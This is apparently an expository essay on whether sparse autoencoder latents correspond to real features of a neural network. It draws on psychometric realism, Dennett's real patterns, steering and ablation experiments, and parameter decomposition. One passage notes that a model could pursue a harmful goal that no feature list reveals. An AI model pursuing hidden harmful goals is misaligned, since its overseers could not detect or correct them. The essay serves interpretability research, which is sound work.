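Calling *g* a "construct" doesn't settle whether it exists. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) compares three answers. (In psychometrics, a latent variable is any unobserved variable in a model, such as a factor, and not a unit of an SAE.) Realists hold that the variable exists whether or not anyone measures it. Constructivists regard it as a product of the human mind, and operationalists as nothing more than the test score.

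| | Realism | Constructivism | Operationalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Ann's score misstate her intelligence? | Yes, because it has a true value | Only in the sense that another score would fit the data better | No, because the score is what "intelligence" means |
| Can two different tests measure the same thing? | Yes | Yes, as a way of organising the results | No, each test defines its own variable |
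| Is the model true? | It is true or false | It can only fit well or badly | It summarises scores |

Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychologists who use factor models are committed to realism. To say that a score estimates something, or that it contains error, there must be a true value that the score can differ from. Operationalists, who define a variable by how it is measured, cannot say that three questions measure one variable, because the first two questions and the last two would define different variables. Constructivists have trouble when two models fit equally well. If "true" only means "fits the data", then a one-factor model and a model with two correlated factors can both be true, and the researcher has estimated the correlation between two variables while accepting that there may be only one.

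Different models often fit the same data equally well. A model with five continuous factors gives the same correlations as one with six distinct types of people, so the correlations behind the five-factor model of personality can't be used to tell whether people differ in degree or in kind. A good fit is not even evidence that the questions measure anything. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins instead of answering questions, and the results fitted a standard model of test scores perfectly.

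Their argument shows what psychologists assume when they use these models, but the assumption could still be false. SAE researchers make a similar assumption, which could also be false, when they say that an SAE "missed" a feature, "recovered" it or "absorbed" it into another latent. These claims only make sense if the feature exists independently of the SAE. In artificial data it does, because the researchers put it there. With a language model, we know that the word "short" starts with S, but this fact about English doesn't establish that the network has a "starts with S" feature that should have been active.

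The direction of causation matters too. Borsboom and colleagues contrast dominance with socioeconomic status. Dominance makes people more likely to say that they would make good military leaders, while a person's socioeconomic status changes because their salary rises. Borsboom (2006) uses this distinction to argue that a principal component can't cause test scores, because an analyst calculates the component from those scores.

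An SAE's encoder likewise calculates a latent's activation from an activation vector the network has already produced, so the latent's activation cannot have caused that vector. Any cause would be a feature the network had computed earlier, which the latent at best measures. The explanation "The latent was active, so the model mentioned San Francisco" therefore depends on the further assumption that the latent measures something the network uses.

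Borsboom and colleagues argue that even if *g* is real, there are limits to what it can explain. Differences in intelligence may explain why Einstein would score higher than his neighbour, but it does not follow that intelligence produced Einstein's answers. The model describes differences between people, not the process inside any one of them, and it can fit a population without fitting any of its members. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that any real cause must also work within individuals. Borsboom credited him with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models in his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*

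This limit applies less to SAEs. Psychologists usually test many people once each, whereas SAE researchers run the same network on millions of inputs, so they analyse differences within one system.

### What a label score measures

As in the random-network experiments, a language model usually names a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The score measures how well that name predicts which other texts activate the latent.

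A label can score well even when it is much too broad. Suppose that, of 100,000 texts, 2,000 are about music and 100 of those are about jazz. A latent is active only on the jazz texts, but a language model labels it "music". The label is tested on 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 random texts that do not. It is right about all 50 jazz texts and about 49 of the others, since only about one of those will be about music, so it scores about 99%. Yet someone who used the latent to find texts about music would miss 95% of them, because it is active only on those about jazz.

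Researchers can catch this error by including texts about classical music and rock, and by sampling weak activations as well as strong ones. If a latent is active on 10,000 passages and researchers label it from the top 20, they haven't looked at the other 99.8%, where it may respond to something else.

Better sampling improves the name but doesn't support the later steps. In the coloured-shapes example, "red" in the six-latent dictionary and "red circle" in the nine-latent one would both get perfect scores, so the score cannot show which is the network's unit. A high score also doesn't show that the network learned the unit, since latents from random networks can score about as well. The test compares a description with activations, so it doesn't measure whether later layers use the latent.

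### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that much SAE research depends on what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, which few researchers would defend if someone spelled it out. It combines the strong linear hypothesis, that a network represents everything as directions, with the assumption that each direction has one meaning that people can understand on its own. If both were true, a long enough list of labelled latents would completely describe the network.

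Smith's first objection is that nobody has a clear notion of a simple concept. "Dog" could be simple, or it could be a compound of all the breeds. If "greyhound" is also simple, it is unclear whether a network should represent it separately or as a variation on "dog". He compares the search for ever longer lists to a Jorge Luis Borges story about a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name, and so loses the system that makes numbers useful.

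He also argues that what a feature means depends on how the network uses it. In small Pythia models, he found latents that helped the model track whether a noun was singular or plural. The texts that most strongly activated them suggested much narrower meanings, so a label based on those texts would have missed what the latents did in that task. Other features might not correspond to anything in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which would be hard to label from the program's inputs and outputs alone.

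The third objection is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. Smith takes this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. If a chess player had to look up every rule before using it, they would also have to look up a rule for applying it, and so on without end. At some point the player must act correctly without looking up a rule. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. It may choose a move because of a search 200 moves deep, and the reason may not be represented anywhere in the program.

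Smith grants that he would be surprised to find a literal search like this inside a language model. But the possibility matters for plans to check a model by listing its features. Bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce, without any internal statement of that goal. If a model pursued a harmful goal in the same way, a complete list of its features might not include the goal.

In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong, not just possibly wrong. He now thinks that versions relying on understandable features always failed because they lead to a regress. If a network understands dogs by activating a "dog" feature, we still have to explain how the feature understands dogs. He thinks SAEs are useful for exploration and that belief in the strong hypothesis has become much less common.

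### What a realist can reply

A realist can drop the assumption that people can understand every feature. The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues defines atoms by how activation vectors add up, without mentioning concepts, so the question of whether "dog" is simple does not arise. Smith considers this version of realism more defensible, though he remains sceptical of it.

Without that assumption, the regress argument is also much weaker. A "dog" feature does not have to understand anything. Earlier layers make it active when the text is about dogs, and later layers use it to choose words. These steps together make up the network's competence with dogs, and the feature can be a real part of them. The regress argument refutes only the claim that understanding dogs consists entirely of having the feature.

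A realist can answer the argument from use by separating a feature from its label. A number in a spreadsheet may play different roles in different formulas, but it is still one number. If the noun latents work like this, Smith's example shows that their labels were too narrow, and the latents may be real.

The objection from tacit knowledge is harder for the realist to answer, because it counts directly against the claim that the list of features is complete. The realist can still claim that some features exist and that an SAE has found them. Smith accepts this, and he agrees that looking for explicit features is a reasonable way to find examples of worrying behaviour. But he rejects the guarantee that the list includes everything worrying.

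Dennett also gives the realist some support in his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, where he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. His example is a row of black and white bars, printed as dots, some of which have been flipped at random. Suppose there are 900 dots and describing the bars takes 50 bits. We then need more bits to specify which dots were flipped.

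| Dots flipped | Bits for the bars and exceptions | Bits for listing every dot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 472 | 900 |
| 25% | 780 | 900 |
| 50% | 950 | 900 |

The bars are a real pattern in the first two rows, though they are not perfectly accurate. In the last row, the dots are pure noise and the pattern is gone.

A second observer might describe the first set of dots with a more complicated pattern that takes 214 bits and leaves only 5% of the dots as exceptions. The exceptions take another 258 bits, so the total is again 472. Dennett held that both patterns can be real and that there need not be a deeper fact that makes one of them the correct description. He applied this to beliefs, where two interpreters might explain a person's behaviour equally well by attributing different beliefs to them.

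If features are real patterns, a small dictionary and a large one can both describe something real in a network, and so can the dictionaries from two training runs. Researchers would not have to choose between calling a latent the network's true unit and calling it their own invention. But they would have to give up the idea of a canonical set, because a pattern can be real in this sense without being unique.

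Dennett's standard is also easy to meet. Armstrong's "compactness" meets it, because three components summarised most of the variation among the metal boxes. *g* meets it too, because with 16 tests a single factor replaces 120 correlations with 16 loadings. It does so equally well whether the correlations come from one cause, overlapping bonds or abilities that help one another. Likewise, regularities in the text can make a latent a real pattern in the activations, even if the network doesn't use it.

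## What interventions show about whether a feature is real

SAE researchers can test whether a network uses a latent by setting the latent to any value, running the rest of the network and observing the result. Nobody can do the same with a person's *g*, which is the best reason to think latents are less doubtful than factors.

Researchers usually change a latent by ablation, which subtracts a latent's contribution from the activations, or by steering, which adds some amount of its direction. The argument then runs as follows:

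1. Changing the latent changes the model's behaviour as the latent's label predicts.
2. Only changing a variable that the network uses could have this effect.
3. So the latent is a variable that the network uses.

Suppose someone adds the direction of a latent labelled "refusal" to a model's activations while it answers harmless questions, and the model starts to refuse. The text stayed the same, so it can't explain the change. Correlations between test scores never provide this kind of evidence. But the second premise of the argument is false.

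### Directions that partly overlap

Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first marks dangerous requests and the second marks chemistry. Later layers compute a refusal score of three times the first number, and the second number does not affect it. If most dangerous requests in the training text concern chemistry, an SAE might learn a single latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8). The table compares this direction with three others of length 1.

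| Direction | Change in refusal score at strength 2 | Strength needed to raise the score by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 6 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | No strength is enough |

The SAE's latent passes the test even though the network reads only part of it. The direction (0.6, −0.8) also passes, though it is 106 degrees away from the latent. Passing the test shows only that a direction has a component along the one the network reads.

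In a real layer, many more directions can produce the same effect. For small changes, the effect on a single measured number depends only on how far we move along one direction. In a layer with 768 dimensions, we can add any vector from the 767 dimensions perpendicular to that direction without changing the number. Even a random direction overlaps slightly with this one, so it can produce the same effect if we push about 30 times as hard. Steering experiments therefore need a baseline of random vectors with the same length as the steering vector.

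Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different steering vectors can have the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each of five traits, such as formality, they averaged the difference in activations across 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They steered with this average, then with the same vector plus a random one at right angles to it, and had classifiers score the outputs. The scores differed on average by only 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

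They conclude that behaviour cannot identify a steering direction. This is right for a single trait score, but the outputs differed considerably. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it shifted the next-word scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering did. Measuring more than formality could therefore have distinguished the two directions.

In their most striking example, they extracted two sentiment vectors for Llama by different methods. The vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but similar effects on sentiment. The two-number example shows how this can happen, though the scores would also be similar if both vectors had weak effects.

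### Equivalent descriptions and unusual activations

The coloured shapes show why some experiments can't separate rival dictionaries. Replacing "red" with "green" in a red circle gives the same vector, (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), in both six-latent dictionaries. The rest of the network receives the normal vector for a green circle either way, so both dictionaries pass the test.

Removing "red" does distinguish the two dictionaries, since the first leaves (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the second leaves (1, 1, 1, 2, −1, −1)/3. But every normal input has exactly one colour, so neither vector occurs on normal inputs. Training did not prepare the later layers for a shape without a colour, so their response to one is weak evidence about how they handle red.

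Strong steering has the same problem. In the refusal example, suppose the chemistry number normally stays between −1 and 1, and a later neuron becomes active only when that number exceeds 5. Adding (0.6, 0.8) at strength 10 raises the number by 8 and activates the neuron. If the neuron also affects refusals, the model may refuse by a route that no normal input uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over such "dormant pathways". Critics of one method argued that activating them gives a false picture of the mechanism, while its defenders replied that the method still predicts and controls behaviour. Both can be right, because an intervention can control behaviour without using the normal route.

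### Removing the same latent from two SAEs

If latents belong to the network, removing a latent should have the same effect as removing its counterpart from another SAE training run. Li tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, training five SAEs for each of three settings. He sampled 128 latents from each SAE and paired each one by direction with a latent from each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. He then removed each latent and its partner separately and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change caused by removing the sampled latent.

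| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Pairs with similar directions and encoder weights | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Share of those similar pairs that passed | 59% | 79% | 89% |
| Latents that passed with all four partners, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

Here "similar" means a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the direction and the encoder weights. Every pair that passed was similar, but 208 of the 512 similar pairs in DINOv2's sixth layer failed. No latent passed when its partner came from an SAE with random directions or when Li shuffled the partners among trained latents.

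Two latents with the same direction can fail because they are active in different parts of an image. If their activations are equally strong overall but have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared difference between their contributions to the layer is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times the squared size of either contribution. Li's limit for the output, in the same squared terms, is 0.25.

Applying that limit to the layer itself predicted the result for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. So most pairs that pass do so because the two SAEs remove nearly the same vectors. This is good evidence that both runs found the same thing, but two SAEs that had both learned "red circle" would also pass. In at least one case, later layers magnified a small difference between the two latents, from 0.18 at the layer to 0.45 at the output, and the discrepancy remained on new images.

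### What a latent detects and what it does

The first premise, that behaviour changes as the label predicts, can also fail. A label usually describes the texts that activate a latent, and the latent's effect may be quite different. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares latents' activating texts with their effects in three SAE designs for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents.

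They first looked for latents that help the model follow patterns in a prompt, such as copying the word that came after an earlier phrase. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to pairs of trigger words, and the model had to give the label for the pair in a new list. Nine latents from one SAE were active on at least 90% of the examples. Removing them reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the chosen latents reduced accuracy more than removing random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, though in one case the difference was only 95.7% versus 98.3%.

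Hoang and colleagues then removed single latents in up to 64 contexts each and compared how the next-word scores changed. If a latent worked like a simple control, removing it would shift these scores in the same direction every time. That happened in only 3 of the 239 cases from the pattern-following tasks. In 74 cases the effects were spread over many directions, and in 159 they fitted none of the categories.

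A latent that helps with copying should have different effects in different prompts, favouring "apple" in one and "car" in another, so no fixed list of words could describe what it does. Only 25 of the 10,632 city latents with enough data had a fixed effect, even though a latent for a fact about a city might seem more likely to have one. Between 14% and 36% of these latents, depending on the SAE design, had effects that stayed within a few dimensions. These results come from one layer of one model, but they show that a latent can affect the output in ways that a label based on its inputs doesn't predict.

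### Several mechanisms in one small network

Researchers also use interventions to test explanations of whole computations. Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation passes such tests, and chose networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could build XOR from simpler steps in different ways. It could compute "A or B" and "A and B" and check that only the first is true, or it could compute "A without B" and "B without A" and check whether either is true.

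Researchers searched a network for circuits, parts that still give every correct answer when the rest of the network is removed. They found 85, and could interpret each as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' values with values from another input and checked whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

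Apart from the small amount of noise in the experiment, XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. Many of the circuits probably differ only by a connection or two. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute up to four functions at once, which suggests that richer tasks rule out more explanations. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

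The experiment shows that more than one explanation can pass a demanding causal test, even when researchers can inspect every neuron. It does not prove that language models have as many explanations.

### Tests that rule out more alternatives

Whether an experiment can distinguish two things depends on what the researcher does and measures. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

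**Specificity** means that an intervention changes the intended behaviour and little else. In the refusal example, pushing along (0.6, 0.8) would also make the model talk about chemistry, while pushing along (1, 0) would not. Each additional output that should stay the same removes some of the 767 free dimensions, but the researcher has to decide which outputs those are. If a network's own feature for danger affects both refusal and tone, a researcher who requires that only refusal change will reject the right direction.

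**Swapping values between inputs** keeps activations closer to their normal range. To move Paris to Japan, for example, a researcher can take the part of the activations that carries the country from a prompt about Tokyo and put it into a prompt about Paris. The model should still give the city's language as French. Hoang and colleagues used this test to choose their city latents and selected between 2,828 and 12,900, depending on the SAE design. A successful swap of that many latents is evidence about the group but provides little evidence about any one latent, because swapping everything in a subspace has the same effect whichever directions we use to describe it.

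**Prediction on new inputs** can expose explanations that fit only the examples used to find them. Joshi and colleagues point to circuits whose removal suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts but which proved unreliable on other prompts. Li's results, by contrast, changed little on 500 new images, where 316, 1,045 and 1,783 pairs passed in the three settings, almost the same as before. New inputs can also narrow the choice of direction. Later layers may read different directions in different contexts, and a vector that works by coincidence in one context is unlikely to work in all of them.

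These tests work best together. A latent that passes all of them very likely overlaps with something the network uses, and the overlap is probably large. But the tests can't distinguish between two descriptions that predict the same result for every intervention tried, as the two dictionaries for coloured shapes do for swaps.

### Units made of weights

Activations change with every input, but the weights of a trained network stay fixed, and they determine what it computes. Parameter decomposition therefore splits the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each table of weights as a sum of simple tables:

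W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads one direction v from its input and writes one direction u to its output. A further term holds whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the sum is always exact. A second network estimates which subcomponents are necessary for each input, and training keeps their number small. The others must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. During training, an algorithm searches for the combinations that change the output most.

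This is stricter than ordinary ablation. Suppose two parts push the output equally far in opposite directions. Both count as necessary because removing either one alone changes the output. But removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unnecessary parts at once would count them as unnecessary.

The requirement also rules out a lookup table. For every training example, we could invent a separate part that gives the right output when all the other parts are off. We would learn nothing from such parts about how the network works, and they would interfere with one another's outputs when several were on together.

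Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, the model used about 10,000, and about 205 were necessary at each position in a text. When they increased the number available from half the standard number to four times that number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, though they counted it slightly differently for this test. In transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. So this method seems to avoid feature splitting, at least in the models tested so far.

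They also report that only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% of latents for one type of transcoder. This is weaker evidence, because a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, which even two decompositions of the same size often don't reach.

When Bushnaq and colleagues changed only the seed, a subcomponent's directions had an average similarity of about 0.5 to their nearest counterparts, up from 0.13 before training. Transcoders reached 0.81 when trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, but only 0.44 when trained, like the subcomponents, to match the model's final output. Part of the disagreement between seeds may therefore come from the training goal, since matching the final output leaves more freedom than matching every layer.

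Using weights doesn't remove the rotation problem either. If U and V have the directions u and v as columns, then UVᵀ = (UR)(VR)ᵀ for any rotation R, just as for factor loadings. For example, a layer that copies two numbers unchanged can be described as copying each number separately or as copying their sum and difference. If only one of the numbers is non-zero on each input, the first description needs one part per input and the second needs two. The method would select the first, but that choice depends on the inputs, because the weights are the same under both descriptions.

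Redundancy can also leave a choice about which part counts as necessary. If either of two parts is enough to produce the output, and having both makes no difference, one of them must count as necessary, but it could be either one.

The trained decomposition also meets its own standard only approximately. When supposedly unnecessary parts were removed in combinations found by a 20-step search for harmful ones, the model's predictions changed moderately (a divergence of 0.83, where 0 means identical). After 320 steps, the divergence was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because the search can combine small random effects that would never occur together in normal use.

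There is some evidence that parameter decomposition can find real mechanisms where they are known. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that an earlier version of the method identified the known mechanisms of small artificial networks better than its predecessor did. In language models, weight-based units are more plausible parts of the machinery than latents, because they add up to the weights and must withstand many more combinations of removals. The case that they are unique is not yet any stronger than it is for latents. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be a whole space of equally good decompositions, all faithful to the network.
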